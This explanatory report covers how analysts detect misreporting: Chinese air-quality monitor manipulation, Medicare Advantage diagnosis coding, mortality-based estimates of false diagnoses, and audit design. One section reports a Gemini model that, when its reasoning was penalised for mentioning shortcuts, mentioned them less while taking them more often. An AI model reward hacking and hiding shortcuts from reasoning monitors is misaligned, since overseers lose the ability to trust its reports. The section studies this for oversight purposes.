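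Greenstone and colleagues tried to reconstruct PM10 levels from before monitoring was automated. They trained a neural network on the readings after automation to predict PM10 from satellite data and the weather, then applied it to the earlier years. Its estimates averaged 29% higher than the levels the cities had reported. This method assumes that the relationship between PM10, satellite readings and weather was the same before and after the switch. The bank makes the same kind of assumption when it applies the effect of a job in its clean data to later applicants, though here the clean data come from the later period.

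### When the monitors change sides

Automatic stations were harder to manipulate, but officials still sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016, the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. Each firm worked in many cities across the country, and the central government paid the firms' operating costs, so that no city could pressure them.

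Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the cities got round this by giving the firms other work. After the reform, the probability that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its own stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, from a base of 12.5%. Those five firms sold similar equipment but had no control over that city's readings. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. There was no increase where leaders were 58 or older when promotions were decided, which made them too old to be eligible.

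Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings stayed the same. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion in these cities undid 65% to 130% of any improvement from the reform.

The gap between station and satellite readings could reflect a real but local improvement. A city might have cleaned up only the few streets around its stations, which would lower their readings without much affecting the average over a large area. If so, you would expect officials to be stricter with factories near the stations. Yet penalties for air pollution fell among firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms 30 to 45 kilometres away, while penalties for noise and water pollution showed no such change. This makes a local clean-up less likely but doesn't rule it out, because factories that had become cleaner would also receive fewer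 penalties.

Another weakness is that the cities chose the timing of the contracts. A firm might have lowered its readings beforehand in the hope of winning one. Fisman and colleagues argue that this would make the measured drop too small, because some of the manipulation would already be in the "before" figures.

Greenstone and colleagues treated the automatic readings as accurate and used them to expose misreporting in the old reports. Three years later, researchers suspected the automatic readings too and needed satellites to check them. A measurement can stop being independent once its results matter to the people being measured, so an analyst can't assume that data that were accurate one year will be accurate the next.

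Spraying water on a sensor is a borderline case, like coaching pupils for a test, because it does clean the air around the sensor. It is a genuine modification if the true feature is "PM10 at the station", but misreporting if the true feature is "PM10 in the air that residents breathe". The second definition is the one that matters for public health, but the sensor measures the first.

### A language model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

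The agent can also be an AI model. Developers train language models by scoring their attempts at tasks, and a model may learn to get a high score by taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write code that passes the tests without fixing the fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this reasoning to check for shortcuts.

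In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. The true feature is whether the model takes a shortcut, and the reported feature is whether its reasoning mentions one. If the penalty had worked as a developer would hope, both shortcuts and mentions of them would have become rarer.

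According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Google also examined the model's solutions and found that features associated with reward hacking had become 26% more common. A developer who read only the reasoning might have thought that the problem was nearly solved. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

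The 61% figure is based on a count of words, so it overstates how much the model stopped disclosing. The share of shortcuts it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of about 28%, so most were still visible in its reasoning at the end of the run.

The model might have written less about shortcuts because its style changed during training. To check this, Google looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. Mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small run that Google didn't use for any released model, and the features of the solutions are only indirect signs of a shortcut. The figures show that a penalty on reports can produce misreporting, but they don't show how often this happens.

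As with coaching, this counts as misreporting whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

### What the designs have in common

Each of these studies used a second source of information that a real change would affect but a false report would not. The agent usually had less reason or less ability to alter this source. For example, a teacher who can change her pupils' answers on a test can't take the supervised retest for them, and a city's environmental bureau can't edit a satellite's readings.

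A second source is most useful when something else changes at a known time. Satellite haze and ground-level PM10 measure different things, so a difference between them on an ordinary day means little. But if they suddenly move apart on the day a city loses control of its readings, or after it gives its monitoring firm a contract, a permanent difference between the instruments can't explain the change. The same is true of patients and hospitals, who often disagree about what illnesses a patient has.

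Most of the studies also included a group or a measure for which lying had little value, such as the "good teachers", sulphur dioxide, or city leaders too old for promotion. The studies relied heavily on these comparisons to rule out innocent explanations. Without such a comparison, an innocent explanation remained possible. For example, American hospitals may have begun to record true complications.

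The second source can be a direct measurement of the true feature or of something the feature affects. A direct measurement, such as the retest, is better where it exists, because the analyst doesn't have to assume that the feature still has the same effect on a later outcome. But it may be expensive or come too late. Analysts can't re-examine every patient behind millions of insurers' diagnosis reports, so they have to check those reports against what happened to the patients afterwards.

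## What do the Medicare data show about insurers' reported diagnoses?

People on Medicare, who are mostly 65 or over, can choose between traditional Medicare, run by the US government, and a private Medicare Advantage plan. In 2025, 55% of those eligible had a private plan. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent body that advises Congress, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the government will pay these plans $615 billion in 2026.

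A private plan gets a set amount for each member, however much care that member uses. If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers would profit by avoiding sick people, so the government pays more for members it expects to cost more. Each member's *risk score* depends on factors such as age and sex and on the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. The average person in traditional Medicare scores 1, and the payment rises in proportion to the score.

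In an example from MedPAC, the government would have paid a plan $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, with $6,726 based on his age and sex and $1,284 on the diabetes. If the plan had also recorded vascular disease, it would have received another $3,620, or 45% more.

The government bases these amounts on how much more people with each recorded diagnosis cost in traditional Medicare. But most doctors there are paid by the procedure and have little incentive to record a condition that wasn't the main reason for a visit. The formula therefore uses incomplete records, which can lead to overpayments even when every insurer is honest.

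Suppose traditional Medicare covers 1,000 people. Of these, 800 cost $8,000 a year each, and 200 have an illness that raises their cost to $11,000. Doctors record the illness for only 100 of the 200. The 900 people without a recorded diagnosis therefore include 100 who are ill, and they cost $8,333 on average. A payment formula based on these averages pays $8,333 for everyone and an extra $2,667 for each person with the diagnosis. A private plan with 1,000 identical members that records all 200 cases gets about $8.87 million for people who cost $8.6 million. The government overpays by about 3%, even though none of the diagnoses is false.

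### Four reasons for a higher recorded rate

If a private plan reports an illness more often than traditional Medicare does, there are at least four possible reasons:

| Reason | Example | Is the diagnosis true? |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses | The plan reports a cancer that doctors cured years ago as current | No |
| Fuller recording | A nurse writes down kidney disease that a busy doctor would have left out | Yes |
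| Different members | People with the illness are more likely to choose the plan | Yes |
| Real differences in health or care | The plan's patients live longer with the illness, so more members have it at any time | Yes |

Only false diagnoses are misreporting, and a plan that prevents real cases can hide them in its total.

*Coding intensity* is the usual name for how thoroughly a plan records diagnoses, true or false. "Upcoding" sounds more like an accusation, but its meaning varies. In *Upcoding*, the economists Geruso and Layton (2015) use the word for everything from extra diagnostic services that patients value to outright fraud, so evidence of upcoding in their sense isn't necessarily evidence of lying.

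### MedPAC's estimate and the dispute over it

MedPAC estimates that the government will spend 14% more on private plan members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. The difference is $76 billion:

| Source of the difference | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Favourable selection | $57 billion |
| Coding intensity | $22 billion |
| Everything else | −$3 billion |

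*Favourable selection* means that private plans attract people who would cost less than their risk scores predict, even if they were in traditional Medicare. For example, two people may both have diabetes, but one rarely sees a doctor. If that person is more likely to join a private plan, the government overpays even though the diagnosis is correct. Most of the $76 billion therefore does not result from how insurers record diagnoses.

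MedPAC projects that coding will make private plan members' risk scores about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires the government to cut private plans' scores by at least 5.9% to correct for this, and the government has never cut them by more than the minimum. The scores therefore remain about 4% too high, which accounts for the $22 billion.

To estimate coding intensity, MedPAC compares people of the same age and sex who also match on whether they qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and whether they live in an institution. It assumes that such people are equally ill on average and attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding. Tests with more characteristics gave similar results. But because the method compares reported rates, it would count a real difference in illness as coding. It also can't separate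 false diagnoses from fuller recording, and MedPAC acknowledges that separating all the causes is "in many cases not possible, given available data". That distinction matters less for MedPAC's purpose, because the government overpays whether diagnoses are false or just more fully recorded.

The estimate for 2025, published a year earlier, was much higher, at 20%. The main reason for the drop is a new formula called V28, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, phased in between 2024 and 2026. V28 removes or limits payments for diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare. MedPAC calculated coding intensity for 2024 under both formulas and got about 18% with the old one and 9% with V28. Both figures describe the same year's diagnoses, so they differ because V28 paid less for some of those diagnoses, not because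 insurers had become more honest.

Insurers may also adapt. The correction reached 5.9% in 2018, but even after it was applied, coding still raised payments by about 3% that year and by 10% in 2022. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, expect something similar under V28, because plans still earn more by recording more diagnoses and companies already sell training and AI tools designed for the new formula.

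Among the ten largest insurers in 2024, coding intensity ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above. Differences between the insurers' members may explain part of this range.

Insurers dispute MedPAC's whole comparison. Better Medicare Alliance's *MedPAC Analysis Highlights Progress, Still Needs to Account for Differences* (2026) objects that the comparison leaves out the extra benefits, lower out-of-pocket costs and coordinated care that members of private plans receive. Lieberman and Ginsburg reply in Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) that MedPAC is measuring how much more the government spends, not judging whether the extra spending is worthwhile. They are not neutral, because Ginsburg is a former vice chair of MedPAC and both men worked on research that the industry has criticised.

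Lieberman and Ginsburg also answer two reports that insurers' trade groups supported. FTI Consulting objects that MedPAC estimates selection from traditional Medicare's data without using private plans' records of care. They reply that the plans' records are too incomplete to compare with traditional Medicare's, and that MedPAC has already dealt with some of FTI's narrower complaints, such as the omission of people with kidney failure.

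The other report, by the data company Inovalon, compared 10,287 people who joined a private plan around their 65th birthday with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare. It concluded that private plans attract costlier people and save Medicare money. Lieberman and Ginsburg object that new retirees don't represent the 35.5 million people in private plans, and point out that another Inovalon study found even more favourable selection than MedPAC did.

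Most of this argument is about selection and the value of private plans, and neither side's evidence shows how many diagnoses are false. A lower estimate from CMS staff does not show this either. They used MedPAC's method and found that if V28 had been fully in force in 2022, coding would have raised payments by only 1.5% to 2.0% after the correction. This is compatible with MedPAC's estimate of 4% for 2026, which allows for growth in coding since 2022.

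### When people move to private plans

Geruso and Layton found a way to rule out one of the four reasons, that private plans have different members. They looked at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county instead of comparing private plans with traditional Medicare.

Suppose a county has 1,000 people on Medicare with an average score of 1, and 100 of them move to private plans. If those 100 are unusually healthy, the average among the people left in traditional Medicare goes up. But the county's average still covers the same 1,000 people, so it changes only if a person's score depends on who insures them. If each of the 100 scores 0.064 higher in a private plan than before, the county's average rises to 1.0064.

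Enrolment in private plans grew rapidly after 2006, and much faster in some counties than in others. Geruso and Layton found that when the share of people in private plans rose by 10 percentage points, the average risk score rose by 0.64 points. This implies that a person's score in their first year in a private plan is about 6.4% higher than it would have been in traditional Medicare. By the second year, the difference may reach 8.7%.

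A sudden decline in health is an unlikely explanation. To raise a county's average score by 6.4%, about 39% of its people would have to develop diabetes. Risk scores also use the previous year's diagnoses, so the effect of a move should show up a year later. An unrelated change in local health would have to show the same delay to explain the result.

Geruso and Layton also followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and moved from commercial insurance to Medicare. Before 65, the gap in recorded illness between those who later chose private Medicare plans and those who later chose traditional Medicare was stable. After 65, recorded illness in the private group jumped relative to the traditional Medicare group.

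These results make it unlikely that private plans' higher scores come only from sicker members, but they don't distinguish false diagnoses from fuller recording. Plans owned by healthcare providers had scores 16% higher than traditional Medicare, nearly three times the difference for other plans. A provider-owned plan has more influence over what its doctors write down, which could help it find overlooked illnesses or record illnesses that patients don't have.

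Other research compares diagnoses with evidence that insurers have less control over. MedPAC describes a study by Meyers and colleagues of doctors who joined large corporate practices. The risk scores of their patients in private plans rose by 25% within two years, but the patients didn't use more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions didn't rise. If the patients had become sicker, their use of care and their prescription-based scores should have risen too.

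MedPAC also cites a study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory tests and medical records to measure how common several conditions actually were. Diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet according to separate research, private plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often. The extra reports could still be true if doctors in traditional Medicare often don't report these conditions, as is probably the case with obesity.

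*Excess Diagnosis Coding In Medicare Advantage* compares the diagnoses on hospital claims with assessments by clinicians in nursing facilities at about the same time, and with deaths soon afterwards. The clinicians assess patients from both private plans and traditional Medicare, so their records are less affected by differences in how the two record diagnoses.

### Diagnoses with no follow-up care

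A patient with a serious illness usually needs treatment for it within a year. MedPAC therefore looked for diagnoses in private plans' 2022 records that had no matching care from a doctor or hospital in the same year. It focused on two methods that plans use to find more diagnoses. In a *health risk assessment*, someone asks a member about their health at a yearly check-up or at home. In a *chart review*, the insurer searches medical records for diagnoses missing from its other data.

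| | Health risk assessments | Chart reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses found in 2022 | 17.1 million | 33.2 million |
| Those with no other record that year | 5.7 million (33%) | 9.0 million (27%) |
| Resulting payments in 2023 | $15 billion | $24 billion |

MedPAC estimates the combined payments at about $34 billion, or 8% of what the government paid private plans in 2023. That is less than the sum of the two amounts, presumably because some diagnoses came from both methods. Together, the two methods accounted for about half of all coding intensity.

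Some of these diagnoses are probably false. MedPAC warns that health risk assessments sometimes rely on patients' own reports and can pick up illnesses that patients no longer have. But we can't treat all 14.7 million as false. A mild chronic illness can go a year without treatment, and plans' records of doctors' visits are incomplete. Chart reviews may also recover true diagnoses that a doctor left off a bill. Traditional Medicare doesn't use chart reviews, so there is no honest comparison group to show how often a true diagnosis from a chart review goes without treatment.

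According to several lawsuits, insurers searched charts for diagnoses to add but didn't remove existing ones that the charts didn't support. This would be a problem even if every added diagnosis were true, because the insurer would be correcting only the mistakes that cost it money.

### Deaths among people who switched

Zapzalka and colleagues are the only researchers discussed here who try to estimate the share of false diagnoses directly from a later outcome, in this case death. They use the estimator they tested on simulated loans. If a plan invents cases of a deadly illness, its members with that diagnosis should die less often than people who really have the illness.

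Their clean data came from 868,255 people who stayed in traditional Medicare in 2018 and 2019. The new data came from 166,539 people who were in traditional Medicare throughout 2018 and spent at least one month of 2019 in a private plan. The researchers left out people under 65, those who also qualified for Medicaid, and those with kidney failure.

They needed trustworthy background information, so they studied people who had switched from traditional Medicare. They adjusted for age, race, sex and 2018 diagnoses, which doctors had recorded before anyone switched. Then they compared how strongly each 2019 diagnosis affected the chance of dying that year in the two groups.

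They included diagnoses that don't affect payments, as placebos. An illness had to raise the chance of death by more than 10 percentage points and appear in at least 1% of the people who switched. Only eight of the 83 paid categories and two of the 99 unpaid ones qualified.

| Diagnosis | Paid? | Estimated misreporting rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysis or weakness on one side | Yes | 21.4% | 2.6% to 31.1% |
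| Malnutrition | Yes | 16.5% | 5.4% to 24.1% |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia | Yes | 14.8% | 3.2% to 24.8% |
| Sepsis and shock | Yes | 14.7% | −0.6% to 19.2% |
| Heart attack | Yes | 8.7% | −3.9% to 19.8% |
| Heart or lung failure and shock | Yes | 4.4% | 1.4% to 14.6% |
| Acute kidney failure | Yes | 2.7% | −3.1% to 13.3% |
| Artificial openings, such as feeding tubes | Yes | −1.7% | −10.9% to 16.9% |
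| Delirium and encephalopathy | No | −1.1% | −10.1% to 6.4% |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −1.8% | −7.4% to 1.2% |

The main results are for cancer and malnutrition, the two paid diagnoses with the largest effects on death. Both estimates were well above zero, while those for the two unpaid diagnoses were close to zero. But only four of the eight paid diagnoses had intervals that excluded zero.

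The intervals are also wide. The estimate implies that about 390 of the 2,646 people who switched and had a diagnosis of metastatic cancer or acute leukaemia didn't have it, but the interval runs from about 85 to 656.

For this diagnosis, Zapzalka and colleagues also made separate estimates for each of the four largest insurers and for all the smaller ones combined. Two of these five estimates were significantly above zero. The researchers didn't test the differences between the estimates, so this doesn't show that those two misreported more than the other three. For delirium, none of the five estimates differed significantly from zero.

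The direct-effect estimate, which compares how often similar people get a diagnosis, was negative for all four diagnoses in the main analysis, meaning that people who switched had fewer of them than similar people who stayed. Anyone looking only at reported rates would therefore have found no sign of misreporting. This is consistent with MedPAC's findings because MedPAC compared all members' total risk scores, while Zapzalka and colleagues studied a few deadly illnesses among people who had only just joined and may have been unusually healthy.

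### Could true diagnoses produce these results?

The clean data suggest that metastatic cancer or acute leukaemia raises the chance of dying within the year by about 28 percentage points. Among people who switched, the effect was about 4 points smaller than the clean data predicted for them, which is about 15% of the 28 points. If something other than false diagnoses can explain those 4 points, the estimated misreporting rate falls to zero.

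Private plans may have recorded more mild cases. If 30% of the true cases were mild and had half the usual effect on death, the method would also estimate about 15%. This is quite plausible for malnutrition, which varies in severity. A doctor in traditional Medicare might record only the worst cases, while a private plan looks for all of them. It is less plausible for metastatic cancer, which doctors rarely overlook, although some such cancers grow slowly.

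There are also other reasons to suspect the malnutrition diagnoses. Zapzalka and colleagues note that private plans had long reported malnutrition much more often than traditional Medicare did, and that CMS later removed it from the payment formula. Both facts are consistent with lying, but also with honest recording of mild cases.

Better care could also reduce deaths. But to explain the whole cancer estimate, private plans would have had to prevent about 4 deaths per 100 patients within a year of the patients joining. That would be a remarkably large effect, and the study contains no direct evidence of it.

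Selective switching is harder to dismiss. People close to death probably rarely change insurer, so cancer patients who switch may have less advanced disease than those who stay. The researchers adjusted for whether someone already had cancer in 2018, but not for how far it had spread.

The study's timing could have a similar effect. Someone who joined a private plan in July 2019 must have been alive in July, while someone who died in February had less chance to switch and would usually count as having stayed. If a fifth of switchers joined halfway through the year, this alone could shrink an illness's measured effect on death by roughly 10%.

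The two diagnoses that insurers are not paid for, delirium and fluid around the lungs, help check for errors that affect all illnesses alike. If late joining or generally better care had produced a false estimate of 15%, the estimates for these two should have been about as high, but the upper ends of their intervals are only 6.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

They help much less with problems specific to the paid diagnoses, such as a search for mild cases. Both unpaid conditions also tend to come on suddenly, so few people would know about them when choosing a plan, whereas many people with cancer would already know they had it. Among the paid diagnoses, sudden conditions such as acute kidney failure mostly had low estimates too, though sepsis was an exception. The difference between paid and unpaid diagnoses may therefore be partly a difference between lasting and sudden illnesses. An unpaid,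 long-lasting and deadly illness would be a better placebo, but none met the study's cutoffs.

The published counts allow another rough check. The two unpaid diagnoses were about 26% rarer among people who switched than among those who stayed, which suggests that the people who switched were healthier. Metastatic cancer and leukaemia were also 26% rarer, so the comparison shows no sign of extra cancer diagnoses. Malnutrition was only 19% rarer, and paralysis on one side was about equally common in both groups, as you would expect if plans had added some cases. This check is weak evidence because it ignores age and assumes that healthier people have proportionally less of every illness, but it supports the results for malnutrition and paralysis better than the one for cancer.

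The true rates could also be higher than the estimates if plans gave false diagnoses mainly to frail patients. The study gives some reason to suspect false reports of particular diagnoses, but not enough to accuse an insurer. Its results shouldn't be applied to the $22 billion for 2026, because they cover only a few severe illnesses among new members in 2019, before V28.

### Audits and court rulings

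CMS audits a sample of a plan's members to check whether their medical records support the diagnoses the plan reported. This is an imperfect test of whether a diagnosis is true, since a doctor can record an illness the patient doesn't have, and a real illness can lack the right paperwork. The audit also doesn't measure coding intensity, because unsupported diagnoses may be just as common in traditional Medicare. MedPAC says the overlap between audit errors and coding intensity is unknown.

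Past audits found many errors but recovered little money. Most contracts audited for 2007 had overpayment rates well above 10%. CMS recovered only $13.7 million from 37 contracts because it limited its claims to payments for the 7,437 people in its samples.

In 2023, CMS issued a rule that would let it apply the error rate in a sample of a plan's members to a larger group of them, starting with payments for 2018. It also decided not to reduce what plans owe to account for unsupported diagnoses in the traditional Medicare data behind the formula. In May 2025, it announced that it would audit all contracts, and it has since identified 355 contracts for the 2019 payment year. Those audits cover only the 10% of each contract's members whose scores CMS expects to fall most, so their error rates won't represent the plan as a whole.

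The insurer Humana sued over the 2023 rule, and a federal court in Texas struck it down in September 2025. The court found that CMS had changed its justification for refusing the allowance and had not properly discussed the costs and benefits. The ruling concerned procedure and did not address whether any insurer's diagnoses were true. By March 2026, CMS had filed a notice of appeal but had not proposed a replacement, so it was unclear how much money the audits could recover.

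From 2027, CMS will also ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer hasn't linked to a particular visit when it calculates payments, as KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) explains. CMS expects this to reduce payments by 1.5%. In a letter to the agency, MedPAC (2026) predicted a much smaller effect, because 80% of the unlinked chart reviews in 2023 matched a visit by the same patient on the same dates. Insurers could keep most of the money by linking those reviews to the visits.

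## What can a decision-maker do once false reports are suspected?

A misreporting rate describes a group of reports and doesn't identify which ones are false. If the bank estimates that 20% of its 400 reported jobs, or about 80, are false, an applicant picked at random from the 400 is still four times as likely to be honest as lying. Likewise, the Medicare estimates suggest that some cancer diagnoses were false but don't show which patients were free of cancer.

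The bank can use the estimate to decide whether checking is worthwhile, and later repayment to decide whom to check first. If it checked 100 reports at random, it would find about 20 invented jobs. It would find about 43 by checking 100 people who reported a job and then failed to repay, because 48 of the 112 people in that group invented theirs. Since that is fewer than half, a missed repayment justifies asking for a payslip but not refusing a loan for fraud.

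When the agent is an organisation, such as an insurer, a high rate comes closer to a finding against the agent itself, because the insurer is responsible for all the diagnoses it submits. But the rate doesn't show whether the insurer invented diagnoses or its doctors were careless.

### Dropping a feature or checking it

Suppose the bank can base its decision only on whether an applicant reports having a job. As before, if a repaid loan earns 1, the bank gains an average of 0.6 per loan to people with a job and loses an average of 0.2 per loan to people without one.

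The mildest response is to discount the feature, so that the bank takes a reported job to mean a 72% chance of repayment instead of 80%. This makes the bank's predictions right on average, and it might then lend less or charge more. The 320 honest applicants then get worse terms because of the other 80, who still get better terms than their own 40% chance of repaying would justify.

If the bank ignores jobs, applicants can't improve their chances of a loan by inventing a job or by finding one. If employment falls back to 200 in every 1,000 applicants, the average loan would lose money, so the bank lends to nobody. The 200 people with jobs lose loans that 160 of them would have repaid.

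| The bank's response | Bank's gain | What happens to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Believe every report | 176 | 320 people with jobs and 80 without get loans |
| Ignore jobs | 0 | Nobody gets a loan |
| Check all 400 reports | 192, minus the cost of checking | 320 people with jobs get loans |
| Check often enough that the 80 find work instead | 240, minus the cost of checking | 400 people with jobs get loans |

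Catching the 80 liars is worth only 16 to the bank, or 0.04 per check. If a repaid loan earns the bank $500, a check has to cost less than $20. Persuading the same people to find work is worth 64, four times as much, so most of the value of checking can come from changing what people do beforehand.

A decision-maker can sometimes avoid checking reports by raising the threshold, as the bank did when it moved its minimum income from $3,000 to nearly $4,000. That works if honest high earners can meet a threshold that is too hard for liars to reach. It doesn't work for a yes-or-no question about employment, because no answer is higher than yes. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that audits are most valuable for features like this, which are informative, easy to fake and limited in range. In the paper's example, at most half of the applicants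 are qualified, and the rest can fake their way past any threshold that the qualified can meet. Without audits, a firm gains nothing from the feature, but with free and perfect audits it gains the feature's full value. Checking a feature isn't worthwhile if it reveals little about applicants even when reported honestly.

### Audits that make honesty pay

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* proves that, if reports are never checked, a fixed scoring rule gives nobody a reason to lie only if it ignores everything people report about themselves. The paper then examines whom an agency should audit when it can carry out only a limited number of audits.

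Reports can be sorted into three kinds. Some must be true, given what the decision-maker already knows. Some must be false, because nobody with that person's known characteristics could truthfully give that answer. The rest are *suspicious*, which here means only that the person could have gained by lying. For a benefit with a fixed cutoff, the best policy is to check every report that must be false, skip those that must be true and choose among the suspicious ones at random. The choice is random because, if a bank checked restaurant workers more often than office workers, people inventing a job would claim to work in an office.

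If the loan is worth 1 to the applicant and a caught liar loses the loan and pays a fine c, then

gain from lying = 1 − (1 + c) × chance of an audit

Suppose the bank can check 60 of its 400 reported jobs. If it spreads the checks over all 400, each applicant has a 15% chance of being checked, and lying becomes unprofitable only if the fine is at least 5.7 times the value of the loan. But if the bank's own records show wages arriving for 100 of the applicants, it can spread the 60 checks over the other 300. Their chance of being checked is then 20%, and a fine of 4 times the loan's value is enough.

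For the same reason, each extra suspicious report lowers the chance of a check for everyone else, so an applicant has to guess how many others will make suspicious reports. This dependence makes it computationally hard, in general, to work out exactly whether honest reporting is in an applicant's interest, although the agency can approximate the answer by simulation.

The same audit policy can lead to different amounts of lying, since lying is safer when many others do it. Estornell and colleagues therefore design their policy for the case with the most lying. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) similarly assume that when several patterns of behaviour are consistent with everyone's self-interest, agents settle on the one that is worst for the decision-maker. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000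 in countable assets, where officials can't verify every claim. Under their assumptions, an agency that adjusts its audit rates after seeing the claims does no better than one that fixes them in advance.

Estornell and colleagues study a model in which applicants can also make real changes. They prove that checking approved applicants at random, with equal probability, is best both for a lender that wants profit and for one that only wants as many people as possible to prefer real change to lying. The lender doesn't need to know how hard real change is for people, because each applicant weighs it against lying for herself.

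A lender can also spend part of its audit budget on making real change cheaper, for example by teaching applicants about managing money. If approval is worth the same to everyone, the best split maximises

money left for audits ÷ remaining cost of real change

where the cost is a fraction of what it was without help. Suppose the budget is 21 units and spending b units on help divides the cost of real change by b + 1. The best plan spends 10 units on help and 11 on audits, which gives 11 ÷ (1/11) = 121, compared with 21 if everything goes on audits. Few real programmes can cut costs that steeply. The general condition is that some share of the budget must reduce the cost of real change by at least the same share, so if a tenth of the budget makes finding work a tenth cheaper, some spending on help is already as good as none.

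Help and audits affect applicants differently. More frequent audits or larger fines benefit the lender but leave the average applicant worse off, because people who would have lied successfully must now make a real effort, go without the loan or risk the fine. The lender collects the most in fines at moderate levels of auditing, because rare audits catch few liars and frequent ones deter most people from lying. A lender that collects a lot in fines is therefore probably auditing too little to change behaviour.

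### The price of faking and the price of real change

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give each feature its own chance of detection, which lets them compare ways of cheating. They call it "gaming" when an applicant changes only what the firm sees, so the word means misreporting here. The price of faking a feature is

cost of faking it + chance of detection × loss if caught

In their example, an applicant needs one more point to be accepted. Acceptance is worth 1 to her, rejection 0 and getting caught −1, so getting caught instead of accepted costs her 2. She can gain the point in four ways:

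| Way to gain the point | Price with a 5% chance of detection | Price with a 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fake her savings and other assets | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Fake her income | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Really raise her income | 0.8 | 0.8 |

She fakes her assets at 5% but earns the credential at 40%, although neither her honesty nor the effort involved has changed. A bank and a university could therefore see very different amounts of lying from identical applicants, so a difference between them doesn't show that one attracts less honest people.

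A chance of detection below 40% is enough. Faking her assets saves the applicant 0.4 compared with earning the credential, and a 20% chance of losing 2 cancels that saving. For income, 15% is enough. But the firm must raise the chance of detection for both. If it raises the chance to 40% for income and leaves it at 5% for assets, she keeps faking her assets and the extra checks achieve nothing.

Finding the best combination of checks is computationally hard in general when there are many features and a fixed number of checks, because stopping one person means blocking every lie that she would find profitable. The problem is no longer hard if the firm aims to deter lying and can buy as many checks as it wants at a fixed price each.

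Making the credential cheaper has a similar effect to checking more. If a subsidy cut its price from 0.6 to 0.3, faking assets would save her only 0.1, and a 5% chance of detection would be enough to make honesty an equally good choice. If every honest route cost more than acceptance is worth to her, audits could stop her from lying, but she would give up instead of improving, so an institution that wants real change has to make sure that people can afford it.

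### Why the best audit leaves some lies

The example has one applicant, but people differ in how much they would lose if caught. An accountant might lose her career, while someone with no savings or professional reputation might lose little beyond the loan.

Suppose 100 people would each save 0.4 by faking, and their losses if caught are spread evenly between 1 and 5. An audit deters a person if the chance of detection multiplied by her loss is at least 0.4.

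| Chance of detection | Smallest loss that deters someone | People who still fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 75 |
| 20% | 2 | 25 |
| 30% | 1.33 | 8 |
| 40% | 1 | 0 |

Raising the audit rate from 10% to 20% stops 50 people from misreporting, but raising it from 30% to 40% stops only 8. If each extra 10 percentage points costs the firm as much as it gains from stopping 20 people, its best rate is about 22%, at which about 20 people still misreport. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove the general version of this result for a firm that must check everyone at the same rate. Eliminating all misreporting is worthwhile only if checks are cheap enough, so some misreporting after a year of audits doesn't show that the audits failed.

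### When more checking does harm

In their models, Estornell and colleagues and Das and colleagues assume that an honest person never fails an audit. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti drop this assumption in part of their paper, which changes the conclusion.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. The other 600 have no honest way to qualify but can fake a qualification, which lowers their payoff by 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1, and being caught rather than accepted lowers the payoff by 2, so faking is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 40%. Each audit programme also wrongly flags honest applicants, at a tenth of the rate at which it catches liars.

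| Chance of detecting a lie | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 0 |
| 20% | 480 | 8 |
| 40% | 0 | 16 |
| 80% | 0 | 32 |

More checking brings large benefits up to 40%. Beyond 40%, there are no lies left to prevent, so any additional wrongful findings are against honest applicants. If wrongful findings are common enough, or the penalties severe enough, qualified people eventually stop applying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that the benefits also rose and then fell in simulations with more varied applicants. The evidence so far comes from proofs and simulations, and a real agency would have to estimate its own rate of wrongful findings to know how much checking brings the most benefit.

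They also show why an institution may choose the wrong kind of deterrent. Applicants in the model respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the loss, so a 40% chance of losing 2 deters them as much as a 4% chance of losing 20. The second policy needs far fewer checks and wrongly flags 1.6 qualified people instead of 16, but each loses ten times as much.

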